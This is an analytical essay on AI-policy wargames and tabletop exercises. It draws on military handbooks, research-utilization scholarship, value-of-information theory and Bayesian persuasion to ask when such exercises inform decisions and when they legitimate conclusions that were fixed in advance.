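# When AI wargames and tabletop exercises legitimate decisions instead of informing them

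## Wargames and tabletop exercises, and why AI policy uses them

A wargame is a simulated conflict or crisis, without real forces, in which the players' decisions affect what happens next. Armies have used wargames for two centuries. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Wargaming Handbook* (2017), two Prussian officers, von Reiswitz and his son, developed the first modern rules in the 1820s, the chief of the Prussian General Staff introduced the game to the whole army, and other countries copied it. Businesses, emergency services and aid organisations adopted wargames later. In the last few years, governments, research groups and AI companies have also begun to gather officials and experts for a few hours, give them an invented AI crisis and ask what they would do.

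The organisers say that the results inform policy. Outsiders have trouble checking this, partly because several different activities go by the same few names.

### What counts as a wargame

Military writers often use Peter Perla's definition of a wargame from *The Art of Wargaming* (1990), which *The Epistemology of War Gaming* (Rubel, 2006) adopts unchanged. Perla defines a wargame as a model or simulation of warfare that uses no actual military forces and whose sequence of events "affects and is, in turn ..." the decisions of players on opposing sides. The last condition matters most because it means that players' choices change the situation in which they must choose next.

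In NATO Allied Command Transformation's *NATO Wargaming Handbook*, a wargame involves a loop in which people make decisions, something resists them, and they respond to the consequences. An older NATO definition lacks this loop. It mentions rules, data, methods and procedures but no players, and the UK Ministry of Defence set it aside for that reason. A computer simulation of thousands of battles with no human players is therefore not a wargame. The handbook covers any conflict or competition, not just war, so the word can also apply to an exercise about an AI crisis.

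A tabletop exercise is a facilitated discussion in which people in assigned roles respond to a scenario, usually with light rules. The scenario is the starting situation and the later events that the designers present to the players. FEMA's *Exercise Descriptions*, a training page from the American disaster-response agency, uses the term for both basic and advanced exercises. In a basic tabletop, the scenario stays constant and the players talk through a list of problems. In an advanced one, the facilitator hands out prewritten messages and works the players' decisions into the story.

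An advanced tabletop is thus close to Perla's wargame. Some games, in turn, resemble tabletops. FEMA allows games whose designers script the consequences in advance, and these fail Perla's test whatever their organisers call them. NATO Allied Command Transformation counts the "seminar" wargame as a wargame, though it is a structured discussion with no formal ruling on what the players' moves achieve.

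"Crisis simulation" and "scenario workshop" are also common terms. A crisis simulation is usually a wargame or tabletop exercise about an emergency, with players in the roles of the ministers, generals or company heads who would have to handle it. The term is used whether or not the players' choices affect what happens next. In a scenario workshop, participants discuss possible futures as themselves, without making moves, often to draft a plan or an agreement. "Exercise" is the usual general term for all of these.

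Insiders use the term BOGSAT, for "Bunch of Guys Sitting around a Table", when somebody has passed off a discussion as a game. Rubel, who chaired the wargaming department at the US Naval War College, includes it in a wider complaint that the field is still more a craft than a discipline and has no accepted criteria for telling a sound game from a worthless one. Readers therefore learn little from what a report calls its exercise. It is more useful to ask whether the players' choices, somebody's judgement of those choices, or a script written weeks before determined what happened next.

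### The course of an exercise

An invented case illustrates the stages. An official must decide whether to fund an AI emergency-response office, a small permanent staff that would coordinate the government's reaction to an AI disaster. A policy institute that wants the office funded offers to run an exercise for the official on the theft of an AI model. In the scenario, foreign hackers copy the file of numbers that makes up a company's most capable model, so they can run it on their own machines. The institute is the sponsor, the party that commissions or pays for an exercise and has a use for its result. The official is the decision owner, the person with authority over the real decision.

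NATO Allied Command Transformation wants the sponsor and the wargame director, who runs the project, to agree on a problem before design begins. They should also agree on no more than three or four objectives and on how the sponsor will use the product. An analyst should be involved from the start. In the invented case, the question might be whether the government needs a new office, or who would take charge in the first two days after a theft. These sound alike, but a game about the second question can produce a long list of confusions without addressing whether a new office is the best way to fix them.

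A designer then writes the scenario with help from subject experts, and a developer tests it on players and fixes what doesn't work. In the theft scenario, someone has to decide how the company finds out, how sure it is, who the thieves are and what they do next.

The director and the sponsor choose the players. They might invite a former national security adviser, a cybersecurity official, an executive from an AI company and perhaps the decision owner or a deputy. Some players may work for the designers, typically those playing the adversary, because the organisers need that side to behave in ways that serve the game's objectives. NATO Allied Command Transformation insists that players should be qualified for their roles and doubts that uninformed ones add much. The UK Ministry of Defence warns that players who share a background and outlook may limit the quality of the game.

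The exercise runs in turns. A facilitator presents the situation and keeps time, the players argue, and at the end of each turn they commit to an action, such as issuing an order or sending a memo to the president. Analysts sit with each team and record its choices and reasons.

The next step is adjudication, which means deciding what happens as a result of the players' moves. Suppose the players order a cloud provider to shut down the computers on which the thieves are running the stolen model. An expert, a computer model or a table of rules can determine whether the shutdown works, or the players can settle the odds among themselves. The ruling sets up the next turn, so whoever makes it has great power over the story. The best-known dispute in American wargaming was about officers who refloated a fleet that the other side had sunk in the 2002 exercise Millennium Challenge. A tabletop with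 a fixed script may have no adjudicator, and the next message arrives whatever the players have ordered.

When play ends, the facilitator leads a closing discussion. The players step out of their roles, explain their choices and say what surprised them. The analysts use this discussion and their own notes to write the after-action report, which describes what happened and gives their conclusions. It may be a long document or a single page of insights. The sponsor gets it first and, in the invented case, passes it on to the official.

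A run is one playing of an exercise by one group. Runs vary widely in length. Major General Grierson's 1905 British wargame about a war between Germany and France took five months, while many AI exercises take an afternoon.

### What organisers want from exercises

The UK Ministry of Defence lists three uses for wargames: education and training, testing plans, and informing executive decisions. Its handbook also repeats Francis McHugh's 1966 advice that a designer should choose one main aim, either giving commanders experience of making decisions or giving them information for those decisions. FEMA's aims for tabletop exercises lean towards rehearsal and include raising awareness, going over plans and roles, finding weaknesses, and "achieving changes in perceptions".

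That last phrase is about as close as official guidance comes to using the word "persuasion", but the purpose is common. NATO Allied Command Transformation lists building consensus among the benefits of wargaming. Rubel says more bluntly that many US government organisations sponsor games to get a wide set of stakeholders to "buy into" a concept. Buy-in, meaning support for a course of action from the people whose cooperation it needs, is at least a tacit purpose of the large annual games in which the US military services examine their future forces.

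Games that build buy-in can also produce learning. Rubel describes a joint game which revealed that none of the military services had invested enough in suppressing enemy air defences to support an early airborne assault, and he calls that usable intelligence. In a homeland security game meant to acquaint organisations with each other, a state emergency agency learned that it had to formally request federal help in a disaster. Both findings were solid, but they concerned facts that somebody could look up afterwards, and a finding that the country needs a new office is harder to check.

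### Why AI policy took up the method

Rubel's explanation of why people play wargames fits AI fairly well. He follows the analyst John Hanley, who sorted problems by what is unknown about them. If the odds are known, as with the likely position of a submarine, planners can calculate. If the unknown is what a rival will choose, they can at least set out the choices. Other problems have significant elements so poorly understood that nobody can state the problem properly. Hanley recommends wargaming for these, calling it a weakly structured tool for weakly structured problems.

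The theft of an AI model has few precedents, so there is hardly any data for estimating how thieves or governments would behave. AI systems also change so fast that a careful two-year study could be out of date on publication, whereas a small team can put together an exercise cheaply. *WhatIf* (2026), a paper on simulation tools for policymakers, uses the term "deep uncertainty" for cases where even the relevant variables cannot be specified in advance, and describes tabletop exercises as a primary tool of crisis management. In *It is time to start war gaming for AGI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a contributor urged exercises with key decision-makers, arguing that the AI safety community had been badly unprepared before and would be again. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means AI that can match people at most intellectual work.) The contributor based the proposal on five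 exercises that the Brennan Center, an American legal institute, ran in 2024, in which 175 participants played out an authoritarian presidency.

Rubel recognises that a game about a weakly structured problem produces weakly structured knowledge. At best, that knowledge indicates possibilities and some likely links between cause and effect, and someone still has to judge how far they hold. NATO Allied Command Transformation therefore recommends using wargames early in a programme of analysis and testing their insights afterwards with other methods. It says wargames are generally unsuitable as the programme's final event. In AI policy, those other methods are often missing. The shortage of data that makes an exercise attractive also makes its conclusions hard to test.

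### From "The Day After" to AI

The format behind many AI exercises dates from the early 1990s, when RAND, a research institute that works largely for the US government, wanted to survey how Washington's policy staff thought about the spread of nuclear weapons after the Cold War. The Air Force paid for the work. Millot, Molander and Wilson (1993), in *"The Day After..." Study*, report four series of exercises with 239 participants from government, Congress, research organisations and the press. Groups of six to twelve acted as advisers to the president and wrote a decision memo at each of three steps. In "The Day Of", something upsets the nuclear status quo. In "The Day After", somebody has used a nuclear weapon. "The Day Before" then goes back months or years and asks which policies would have prevented the crisis or softened it. The team decided against a two-sided game because each game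 might have gone differently, making the groups hard to compare, and because running the games would have distracted the researchers from observing. They chose a tabletop exercise instead and used it to collect opinions. They claimed to have found the main schools of thought in Washington, but did not claim a statistical result. The recommendations come from the third step, which participants reach only after going through the disaster.

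RAND used the three steps again in 1995 for attacks on computer networks. Its Center for the Geopolitics of AGI now runs a two-hour version called "Day After AGI". Girven of RAND describes the goal as "not prediction but preparedness", and RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* page reports hundreds of simulations. Other researchers built Intelligence Rising, a game about an AI race, with a different design. Governments and companies, including the US cybersecurity agency CISA, have since run their own exercises.

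### The official's problem

The 1995 exercises closely resemble the case of the invented official. The Pentagon had just set up a board on information warfare, and the staff of an assistant secretary of defense asked RAND for help. Molander, Riddile and Wilson (1996), in *Strategic Information Warfare*, describe six runs of an exercise in which Iran attacks American and Saudi networks during a crisis in the Persian Gulf. More than 170 people took part, including four-star officers and chief executives. The team sketched four scenarios and, after consulting the sponsor's staff, chose the Gulf as the one most likely to seem credible to senior players. Molander and colleagues acknowledge that they purposely packed the threats they had come across into one short period and set them at their "high end".

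In most groups, players came to see the danger as more serious during the exercise, though they never agreed on how serious it was. They widely agreed that the government should first put someone in the Executive Office of the President in charge of the whole problem.

The published account fits two readings, and both may be true. Experienced people may have noticed a real gap when they gave a neglected subject their full attention for the first time. Or they may have concluded that somebody should be in charge because they had spent hours in a crisis designed to overwhelm them, where one of the lessons was that nobody may know who is.

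The invented official will be in the same position. The players will struggle to work out who can order what, and the after-action report will recommend an emergency-response office. The sponsor, who already wanted one before the exercise, will send the official the report with a covering letter. If the official then funds the office, what would show that the exercise informed that decision?

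## What it means to inform a decision and what it means to legitimate one

If the official funds the emergency-response office, the sponsor will say that the exercise informed the decision, and the official will probably agree. "Informed" can describe an official who changed course after finding something unexpected in the after-action report, but also one who wanted the office all along and cited the report to justify it at a budget hearing. Scholars have tried to tell such cases apart since the 1970s, and although most of them studied ordinary research, their distinctions carry over well to wargames.

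### What organisations do with evidence

Carol Weiss's 1979 paper *The Many Meanings of Research Utilization* lists seven things people can mean when they say that policymakers use research. The most familiar is problem-solving, in which a study supplies knowledge that a decision maker lacks for a pending decision. According to AcaWiki's summary of the paper, several conditions must coincide for this to happen. Somebody must have a well-defined decision to make and the authority to make it. The issue must depend at least partly on information. The findings must be clear and well supported, arrive while that person is working on the problem, and not offend strong political interests. Weiss thought it "wildly optimistic" to expect all this. She believed commissioned studies did occasionally affect decisions directly, but usually small ones.

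Some of Weiss's other meanings of research use have little to do with finding things out. In political use, people who have already taken a position use research to support it. In tactical use, the content hardly matters, because an agency under attack can point out that it is doing research or borrow prestige from the well-known researchers it works with. Weiss also described enlightenment, in which ideas gradually shape how officials see a problem, and nobody can name the decision that they changed. She thought most social research had its influence this way. Carrie Conaway, who has spent her career connecting research with policy, suspects that this is far more common than the direct use most people assume. The National Research Council's *Using Science as Evidence in Public Policy* (2012) quotes Weiss's warning that wrong and oversimplified ideas spread the same way, so the result may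 look more like "endarkenment".

Martha Feldman and James March asked in 1981 why organisations gather so much information that they never use. Eight to Late's *The unspoken life of information in organisations* (2012), a blog post on their paper, describes organisations that request reports and do not read them, or act first and receive the information later. A textbook decision maker would gather what is relevant before deciding, use all of it, and ask for more only when it ran out. One reason for the difference is information overload. Another is that managers who expect to be blamed in hindsight have good reason to have looked into everything. Information also has symbolic value. Where people admire rational choice, a thick file signals that somebody competent made the decision properly. On that account, an exercise with forty experts can reassure everyone even if nobody reads the after-action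 report.

In *The Political Uses of Expert Knowledge*, the political scientist Christina Boswell asks why officials keep commissioning research that they ignore. Electoral pressure, overwork or badly written studies could each explain why they ignore it, but not why they keep commissioning it. She argues that expertise has two symbolic uses alongside the instrumental one. In its legitimizing use, an organisation that visibly draws on experts looks competent and strengthens its claim to money or jurisdiction. In its substantiating use, expertise lends authority to a particular policy and undermines the rival's. In *The Return of the Expert*, written early in the COVID-19 pandemic, Boswell (2020) adds that expertise can also serve as insurance, because the government can blame the scientific advice if things go wrong.

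### Two definitions

An exercise informs a decision when it gives the decision owner evidence that could have come out differently and that bears on which choice is best. Suppose the players in the theft scenario cannot work out who may order a cloud provider to shut down the thieves' computers. The official has learned something, because someone at the table might have known. But the confusion is a reason to create a new office only if the office would deal with it better than, for example, a two-page agreement among the existing agencies. If the exercise never compared the two, the official has evidence of a problem but almost none about which solution to choose.

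Legitimation means using an exercise to make a conclusion already reached look tested, expert-backed or widely shared. This is closest to what Boswell calls substantiating. Her term "legitimizing" refers to uses that concern an organisation's reputation. For example, a ministry might run an AI exercise to be seen taking AI seriously, without promoting any policy.

Both definitions leave open whether the decision changed, so a change, or the lack of one, is poor evidence of whether an exercise informed it. In the summer of 1941, Japan's Total War Research Institute ran a forty-day simulation whose players concluded that Japan could not win a long war against the Allies. Downes-Martin, who studies how wargames can deceive decision makers, recounts that the players presented their report to the prime minister and cabinet in late August, and that the army minister, who became prime minister two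 months later, forbade them to make it public. Japan went to war in December. The exercise still informed the cabinet, because it gave them unwelcome evidence on the exact choice they faced. Legitimation, by contrast, can move a budget without anybody learning anything.

Motives are also hard to identify. The National Research Council concedes that the boundaries between kinds of use are blurred, that nobody has access to users' thoughts, and that users themselves probably could not draw the line. So it makes sense to look for signs that outsiders can see, and Boswell (2008) proposes some in *The Political Functions of Expert Knowledge*. Officials who want research for its content take a close interest in the findings and care little who is watching. Officials who want backing for a position care about the choice of topic and the usable findings, show little interest in method, and publicise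 selectively. Boswell applied these signs to the European Commission's work on immigration, which she chose because she expected symbolic use there, so the case can show that such use is plausible but is weak evidence of how common it is.

### Persuading, teaching, rehearsing, coordinating and stalling

Organisers also have other purposes, most of them harmless. The broadest is persuasion. Sound evidence persuades people, and so does an advocate's speech, but listeners know the speech is advocacy and can allow for that. Legitimation is a form of persuasion that borrows the authority of a test.

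When a game is used for teaching, the instructor knows the lesson beforehand and everyone understands that. The German army between the world wars used games to form its officers' characters and to see how they thought. Downes-Martin points to a 1927 game at the defence ministry whose players included seventeen fairly junior officers. During the Second World War, six of them became four-star generals, ten became field marshals and one became a grand admiral. In a rehearsal, players practise a response that somebody has already chosen. In November 1944, Field Marshal Model's staff were gaming a possible American attack when news arrived of an actual one, and within minutes one of the generals at the map table was issuing real orders to a panzer division.

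Coordination means finding out who does what and whom to call, which is what the state emergency agency in Rubel's homeland security example got from its exercise. An official who would rather not decide this year can also announce an exercise to delay the decision. The exercise can serve this purpose without supporting any conclusion, as long as it is unfinished. The National Research Council lists delay among the reasons why organisations collect information that they don't intend to take seriously.

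Any of these can turn into legitimation in the write-up. For example, if an instructor teaches twenty officers a new doctrine and then reports that they examined it and found it sound, rather than that they learned it, the report presents the lesson as a test that nobody carried out.

### The charge, premise by premise

Critics who accuse an exercise of legitimating a decision tend to run several claims together. Spelled out, the argument goes like this:

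1. The organiser held the conclusion before the exercise.
2. The design could hardly have returned another.
3. The organiser presents the result as a finding.
4. The audience treats it as evidence.
5. So the exercise misleads the audience.

An organiser's prior belief doesn't by itself mean that an exercise legitimates a decision instead of informing it. Nearly everyone who runs an exercise has a view, since people rarely spend months on a subject that leaves them indifferent. The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson, in *Uses of Value Judgments in Science*, defends a place for values in research. She locates the fault in value judgments that drive an inquiry "to a predetermined conclusion", which a hunch alone doesn't do.

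It is also hard to say whose belief counts. At the American command behind Millennium Challenge 2002, contractors outnumbered military and civilian staff for most of its brief history, and War on the Rocks' *Six Rules for Wargaming* warns of hangers-on who use a growing game to "validate" their pet projects. Timing matters too, because beliefs can change during a project. Regnier, in *Preparing for War*, studied the RAND game of 2014–2015 in which Russian forces overran the Baltic states within about 36 hours. RAND's researchers at first expected NATO to repel an attack easily, yet Regnier also holds that the game's explicit purpose was to push decisions towards sending more troops. Both accounts may be right if the researchers became convinced along the way.

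Prior belief in an answer is still a reason to examine an exercise more closely. Downes-Martin (2014), in *Your Boss, Players, and Sponsor*, complains that sponsors too often arrive with a preconceived answer they want to advocate. He cites a finding that nearly all perpetrators of scientific fraud thought they already knew the answer, were under career pressure, and worked in fields where nobody expects an experiment to repeat precisely. He thinks one must accept the possibility that all three conditions apply to the senior people around any important national-security game. That is at least as plausible for AI exercises, where no two groups of players are alike and careers depend on the subject.

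The claim about design matters much more, and the best objection to it is that a result may be predictable because it is true. If a hundred groups plan the evacuation of a tower with a single staircase, all hundred will want a second one, even though nobody has rigged the exercise. The premise should therefore say that the exercise would have reached the same conclusion even if that conclusion were false. This can be put in terms of probabilities, but the plain version is enough to sort most cases. In the theft scenario, the question is whether the players would still have recommended a new office if the country's existing agencies could cope perfectly well. They probably would have if the designers packed six emergencies into two hours, left out the existing procedures and ended by asking which new body would have helped.

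One exercise can test one claim and merely legitimate another. RAND's Baltic game had maps, pieces, dice and a team playing NATO, so NATO could in principle have held out, and the design left that military question at least partly open. But the scenario began with a Russian invasion, so no player's move could have shown that Russia was unlikely to invade, as some scholars believed. Regnier argues that the design left preparation for war as the only well-founded response. If that is right, the game could inform NATO about how long its forces would last, but could only legitimate the view that it should send more.

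The caveats in an exercise report tend to disappear as other people pass its results on. The National Research Council quotes the political scientist Gormley's observation that people translate, condense and repackage research before anyone uses it. Organisers often protest that they offered "insights" and never claimed a finding, and the careful ones say what these insights are worth, as the RAND team did with its nuclear exercises in 1993. This is a fair defence of careful organisers, and it would answer the criticism if readers saw only the original wording. But a line such as "thirty former officials concluded that the country needs an office" may be accurate and still read like a result. The organiser can't control every headline but does write the summary and the covering letter.

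Perhaps nobody believes these reports anyway. Feldman and March thought a decision maker would be unwise to treat information from interested parties as innocent, and a congressional aide generally knows what an institute wants before opening its report. In *The Day After 2*, Lawson (2026) argues that when AI companies rehearse for the aftermath of a catastrophe, their real audience is Congress, and that news media treat the scenario itself as evidence of the threat. He also says that disaster stories of this kind often backfire, which suggests that audiences do not simply believe them.

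Sponsors' willingness to pay for an exercise doesn't show that it convinces anyone, since organisations pay for plenty of information that has no effect. Boswell's conditions are a better guide. She expects expertise to serve as backing where people contest a policy but agree that evidence should settle the dispute. Where they see a clash of values, a staged exercise will probably convince few of them. Even sceptical readers will struggle to discount a report by the right amount, because that requires knowing how the exercise worked, and most readers never see that.

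The last step is weaker than it looks, because the conclusion may be true, in which case the audience seems to have lost nothing. But the audience is still wrong about how well supported the conclusion is. An official who thinks a test has settled the matter will stop looking for cheaper alternatives and will overrate the next exercise too. *Concerns about Contextual Values in Science and the Legitimate/Illegitimate Distinction* (De Melo-Martín, 2024) lists worries that people have about values in research, including distorted knowledge, the imposition of values on others and the loss of public trust. The last two apply even when the conclusion is right. How much emergency power a government should hold is partly a question of priorities, and a staged exercise can settle it while making the answer look like a factual finding.

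The most important claims are therefore that the design would have produced the conclusion whether or not it was true, and that the organiser still presented it as a finding. Prior belief matters much less. A careless designer with no opinion might write a scenario with only one sensible answer. Strictly, that is bad inquiry rather than legitimation, because nobody had reached a conclusion beforehand, but it misleads the reader of the report in the same way. Prior belief matters for assigning blame and as a reason to inspect the design. The more the audience trusts the report, the more damage it does.

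### Hard cases

Suppose the policy institute is certain that the country needs the office but still runs an open exercise. It asks a sceptic to help write the scenario, gives players the existing procedures, and has half the groups respond with the agencies as they are. This exercise can inform the decision despite the institute's certainty. The philosopher Susan Haack (1995) recalls Charles Peirce's term "sham reasoning" for making a case for a conclusion fixed in advance, and an institute that is prepared to accept an unfavourable result isn't doing that. But the institute must also be willing to publish such a result. If it would have withheld an unfavourable report, the official only ever receives favourable ones, and the open design does the official no good.

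Suppose the institute rigs the exercise and its conclusion happens to be right. The country does need the office, the official funds it, and the next theft is handled better than it would have been otherwise. The exercise is still legitimation, because it gave no one any evidence that the office was a good idea. The institute would no doubt reply that it had other, better reasons for its view, but then it should have sent the official those reasons. Every sponsor can claim to have been right, including those who are wrong, and an official who reads two rigged reports with opposite conclusions can't tell which one to believe.

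In another case the official has already funded the office, and a tabletop in its first month looks only for flaws in how it will work. The exercise can't inform the choice to create the office, because that choice has already been made. It can inform dozens of smaller choices about staffing, phone lists and legal authority, and it does so if the players are free to find the flaws. Players don't always have that freedom. In the Japanese navy's games before the battle of Midway, the staff dismissed the possibility that American carriers would appear on their fleet's flank, where the carriers did appear. Downes-Martin blames the seniority of the officers who held this belief, which kept designers and analysts from challenging them. Even an honest search for flaws turns into legitimation if its report says that the exercise "confirmed the need" for the office, because the exercise didn't examine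 whether the office was needed.

An exercise can teach the players a lot even when the sponsor learns nothing. If the players have decisions of their own to make, the exercise may well inform those. After the theft scenario, for example, a company's security chief might change who can copy the model file because another player showed that the old arrangement was easy to beat. If the players instead learned something that the designers wrote into the scenario, they received a lesson, which is fine when it is true and they know that they are being taught. It becomes a problem when the sponsor then cites the players' agreement as evidence. The reader is told that twenty experts agree, but not that the organisers had briefed them first.

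### The case for building agreement

Many organisers mainly want buy-in. Their exercises look suspect by the tests so far, but the case for them is stronger than critics usually acknowledge.

The National Research Council says that in almost every real decision, no single person has the power to take a piece of research and apply it. Many people share the decision, and using evidence involves building coalitions, persuading, and accommodating conflicting values. When an AI model is stolen, for example, the company has to report the theft promptly, the cloud provider has to switch off machines that earn it money, and an intelligence service has to share information it would prefer to keep to itself. The official handling the response may be able to command hardly any of them. A second-best plan that they all follow is better than an excellent one that half of them ignore, so their support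 is part of what makes a plan good.

New dangers make this more pressing. Weiss thought that policymaking bodies are unlikely to be receptive to research until people agree that a problem is urgent and roughly what kind of action is possible. A study sent to them generally won't produce that agreement, but a shared experience may. Boswell, drawing on the sociology of organisations, notes that organisations depend on their members' commitment and develop common beliefs and rituals that guide action. People who have spent an afternoon in the same invented crisis know what the others are afraid of and can refer back to events in the exercise, such as a cloud provider refusing to act. They have also argued over the plan, so they are more likely to feel that it is theirs.

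Defenders can add that critics apply a standard that policy rarely meets. The National Research Council cites an estimate that programmes counted as evidence-based received less than 0.2% of US nonmilitary discretionary spending in 2011. It seems harsh to expect a two-hour tabletop to be a decisive test. Even partisan evidence has merits. The council points out that when one side argues from evidence, its opponents find it harder to ignore the subject and have to produce their own evidence. An institute's slanted exercise might provoke a rival to run a better one.

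Agreement on a bad plan can be worse than disagreement, because people who would have objected no longer do. Organisers can't learn from an exercise built to win support whether the plan deserves it, so using one this way is defensible only when they have good reasons from elsewhere to favour the plan. In AI policy, where exercises often stand in for missing data, organisers may have no such reasons. They would then be relying on the same exercise to justify the plan and to win support for it.

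Where there are independent reasons for a plan, using an exercise to build buy-in is defensible only if the organisers tell the players, and everyone who later relies on the report, that they ran it to build support for a plan they already favoured. People who know this may still be moved by the experience and impressed by who took part, but they won't mistake the agreement for the outcome of a test.

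Being open about an exercise's purpose has a real drawback for the sponsor of a contested policy, who would like the policy to look tested. Candour probably weakens the exercise's effect, though not as completely as some organisers will fear. But buy-in has to last until an actual crisis, months or years away, and support that would disappear once people learned why they had been invited is of little use to anyone planning for one. Plenty of exercises still work when their purpose is disclosed. People don't mind that a fire drill has a purpose, and FEMA is open about wanting to change perceptions.

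Half-openness is harder to judge. Officers who attend the US military services' large annual games presumably know that winning support is part of the point, but a legislator who reads the summary may not. Downes-Martin advises game directors to find out at the first meeting who the sponsor's intended audiences are and when the sponsor needs results in order to influence them. He means this as a step in good design and treats the influencing as ordinary. Those audiences are also the people who need to be told the game's purpose. For the invented official, two sentences in the covering letter could explain that the institute wanted this office before it ran the exercise, and that it ran the exercise to win support for the office.

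## Testing whether an exercise could have informed the decision

The value of information, a concept from decision theory, combines both conditions for informing a decision, that the result could have been different and that it bears on the choice. It is how much better a decision owner expects to do by choosing after seeing a result than by choosing without it. *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems* cites Schlaifer's 1959 version, which measures the benefit in money, and Howard's 1967 version, which defines it as the most a decision maker should pay to see the result.

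### What a result is worth

Suppose the official deciding whether to fund the emergency-response office scores 1 for a right choice and 0 for a wrong one. She thinks there is a 30% chance that the country needs the office. If she had to choose today, she would turn it down, with what she believes is a 70% chance of being right. Because she considers funding an unneeded office as bad as failing to fund a needed one, she will fund it only if her estimate reaches 50%.

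The general comparison has a long history. The statistician I. J. Good published the standard proof in 1967, and Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, reports that Frank Ramsey had sketched a version in two manuscript pages in the 1920s. In symbols, the value of an exercise is

V = Σₑ maxₐ Σₛ P(s) · P(e | s) · U(a, s) − maxₐ Σₛ P(s) · U(a, s)

where s is a possible state of the world (the country needs the office, or it doesn't), a is a choice, e is a possible result of the exercise and U(a, s) is the score for making that choice in that state. The part after the minus sign is what she expects from the choice that looks best today. In the part before it, she picks the best choice afresh after each result, and the formula weights each result by how likely it is.

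Now suppose that the exercise can only leave her at 0.2 or 0.45. Her possible later beliefs have to average out to her present 0.3, because if she expected the exercise to make her more favourable, she should be more favourable already. So she must expect to land on 0.2 in 60% of cases and on 0.45 in the other 40%. She turns the office down in both cases, and is right 80% of the time at 0.2 and 55% of the time at 0.45. On average she is right 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.55 = 0.70 of the time, the same as without the exercise. The exercise has zero value because neither result would change her decision, even though one would raise her belief by half.

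By contrast, an exercise could inform her decision if its result is "needed" 80% of the time when the country needs the office and 10% of the time when it doesn't. That result raises her probability that the office is needed to about 0.77, and the opposite result lowers it to about 0.09, so she funds the office only after the first. She is now right 87% of the time, which makes the exercise worth 0.17. A perfect exercise would be worth 0.3, the most that anything a sponsor offers her on this question can be worth.

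Good proved that free information never has negative value for someone who uses it properly. Skyrms names two cases in which its value is zero: every result leads to the same choice, or the decision maker is already certain what the result will be. An exercise falls into the first case when the official has already made up her mind, and a tabletop falls into the second when its script leads to one conclusion.

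The theorem also assumes that finding out doesn't change the facts. Skyrms illustrates how this can fail with an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello has to keep a match dry and tests whether it is dry by lighting it. Exercises can also change the facts, usually for the better. If the agency heads settle over lunch who will call the cloud provider after a theft, the country may need the office less after the exercise than before it.

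A report can contain a lot of information without helping anyone make a decision. *Bits, Bangs, or Bucks?*, Washburn's paper on valuing information in war, describes a gunner who sees a tank that is probably the enemy's (0.9) but may be friendly (0.1). The tank's serial number is equally likely to be odd or even. By the usual measure of information, learning whether the number is odd or even provides 1 bit and learning the tank's allegiance only 0.469, because the gunner is less sure about the number. But only the allegiance helps him decide whether to fire. After-action reports can also contain many findings that don't help with the decision. For example, players' confusion about who may order a shutdown isn't a reason to create an office if a two-page agreement would clear it up just as well.

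Washburn also describes a case in which analysts calculated the value of information. In a model of air attacks, planners could expect a score of 119.4 without a weather forecast and 139.7 with one. The forecast was worth about 20 points because planners would choose a different attack plan after a different forecast. He adds that information is worthless to anyone who lacks the power to use it. If the legislature has already fixed the official's budget, even an excellent exercise has no value for her choice about the office, though it might have some for a legislator.

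### When the sponsor reports everything

An exercise that can change a decision-maker's choice may still do her no good. In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) show that somebody with an interest in the outcome can change a rational person's action without hiding anything. Their example is a prosecutor who wants a conviction whatever the truth, and a judge who wants to be right. Both start with a 30% probability that the defendant is guilty. The prosecutor chooses which witnesses to call and which forensic tests to run, but the law requires him to report the full outcome. The judge knows how he designed the investigation and why, but she still convicts 60% of the time.

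Kamenica and Gentzkow wrote about prosecutors, lobbyists and salespeople, and wargamers do not seem to have taken up their model, so applying it to exercises is an extrapolation. It takes little adjustment, though. The policy institute stands in for the prosecutor and the official for the judge. The institute designs a game that always comes out as "needed" when the country needs the office. The game also comes out as "needed" 3 times in 7 when the country doesn't need the office, perhaps because the scenario is hard enough that even competent agencies do badly. The institute reports the result truthfully and lets the official inspect the design.

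She sees "needed" with probability 0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7 = 0.6. The country really needs the office in half of those cases, so her belief rises to exactly 0.5 and she funds it. In the other 40% of cases she learns for certain that the country doesn't need it. Before the exercise, she turned the office down every time and was wrong in the 30% of cases where the country needed it. Now she funds it 60% of the time and is wrong in the 30% of cases where the result is "needed" but the country doesn't need it. She is right 70% of the time with or without the exercise.

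In every row of the table, the game comes out as "needed" whenever the country needs the office. The rows differ in how often it also comes out as "needed" when the country doesn't.

| False "needed" results | Her belief after "needed" | How often she funds the office | How often she is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 100% | 30% | 100% |
| 1 in 7 | 75% | 40% | 90% |
| 2 in 7 | 60% | 50% | 80% |
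| 3 in 7 | 50% | 60% | 70% |
| 4 in 7 | 43% | Never | 70% |

Down to the fourth row, each ten-point rise in the institute's chance of funding lowers the official's accuracy by ten points. At 3 in 7, the institute gets the whole benefit of the exercise. If it goes any higher, a "needed" result no longer persuades her and she rejects the office again. An official who fears a botched emergency more than a wasted budget would fund the office at a lower probability of need, so she is easier to persuade. If she funds at 0.4, the institute can get its office 75% of the time.

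This exercise barely meets the definition of informing, since its result could have been "not needed" and bears on the choice. But it is useless to the official. Even if her probability was 0.3 on Monday and she funds the office on Friday, after an exercise that the sponsor reported honestly and whose design she understood, that doesn't prove she was usefully informed.

Occasional unwelcome results don't show that a sponsor's exercises are fair, either. The institute in the example publishes "not needed" 40% of the time, and without those results "needed" would persuade no one. Kamenica and Gentzkow describe a car salesman who tells some customers that a car isn't for them, which makes the others more willing to buy.

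Whenever the official funds the office, she is exactly indifferent between funding it and not. Kamenica and Gentzkow point out that even a little additional evidence after the result would therefore leave the judge better off, and the same is true of an official who makes one phone call to an agency the institute left out. Real sponsors can't deliberately set the error rate at 3 in 7, since nobody knows the error rates of a tabletop exercise. But they can learn from experience which scenarios are well received, and a designer who keeps adjusting a game until it convinces people may end up near that rate without calculating it.

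### When the sponsor reports only the runs it likes

The model assumes honest reporting, which Kamenica and Gentzkow acknowledge is a strong assumption. They think it is reasonable in settings such as drug trials, where major journals will consider a trial only if researchers registered it before enrolling anyone. A policy institute that runs a tabletop exercise generally doesn't have to register it in advance.

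Suppose a single run gives the result the institute wants 30% of the time. The chance that at least one of five independent runs gives it is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%. With ten runs, the chance is about 97%. Runs are seldom independent, since they share a scenario and often a facilitator, and this lowers the figures somewhat. But an institute can also be selective without hiding a whole run. It can split one event into five groups and write up the liveliest, or treat the runs that went badly as tests of the materials.

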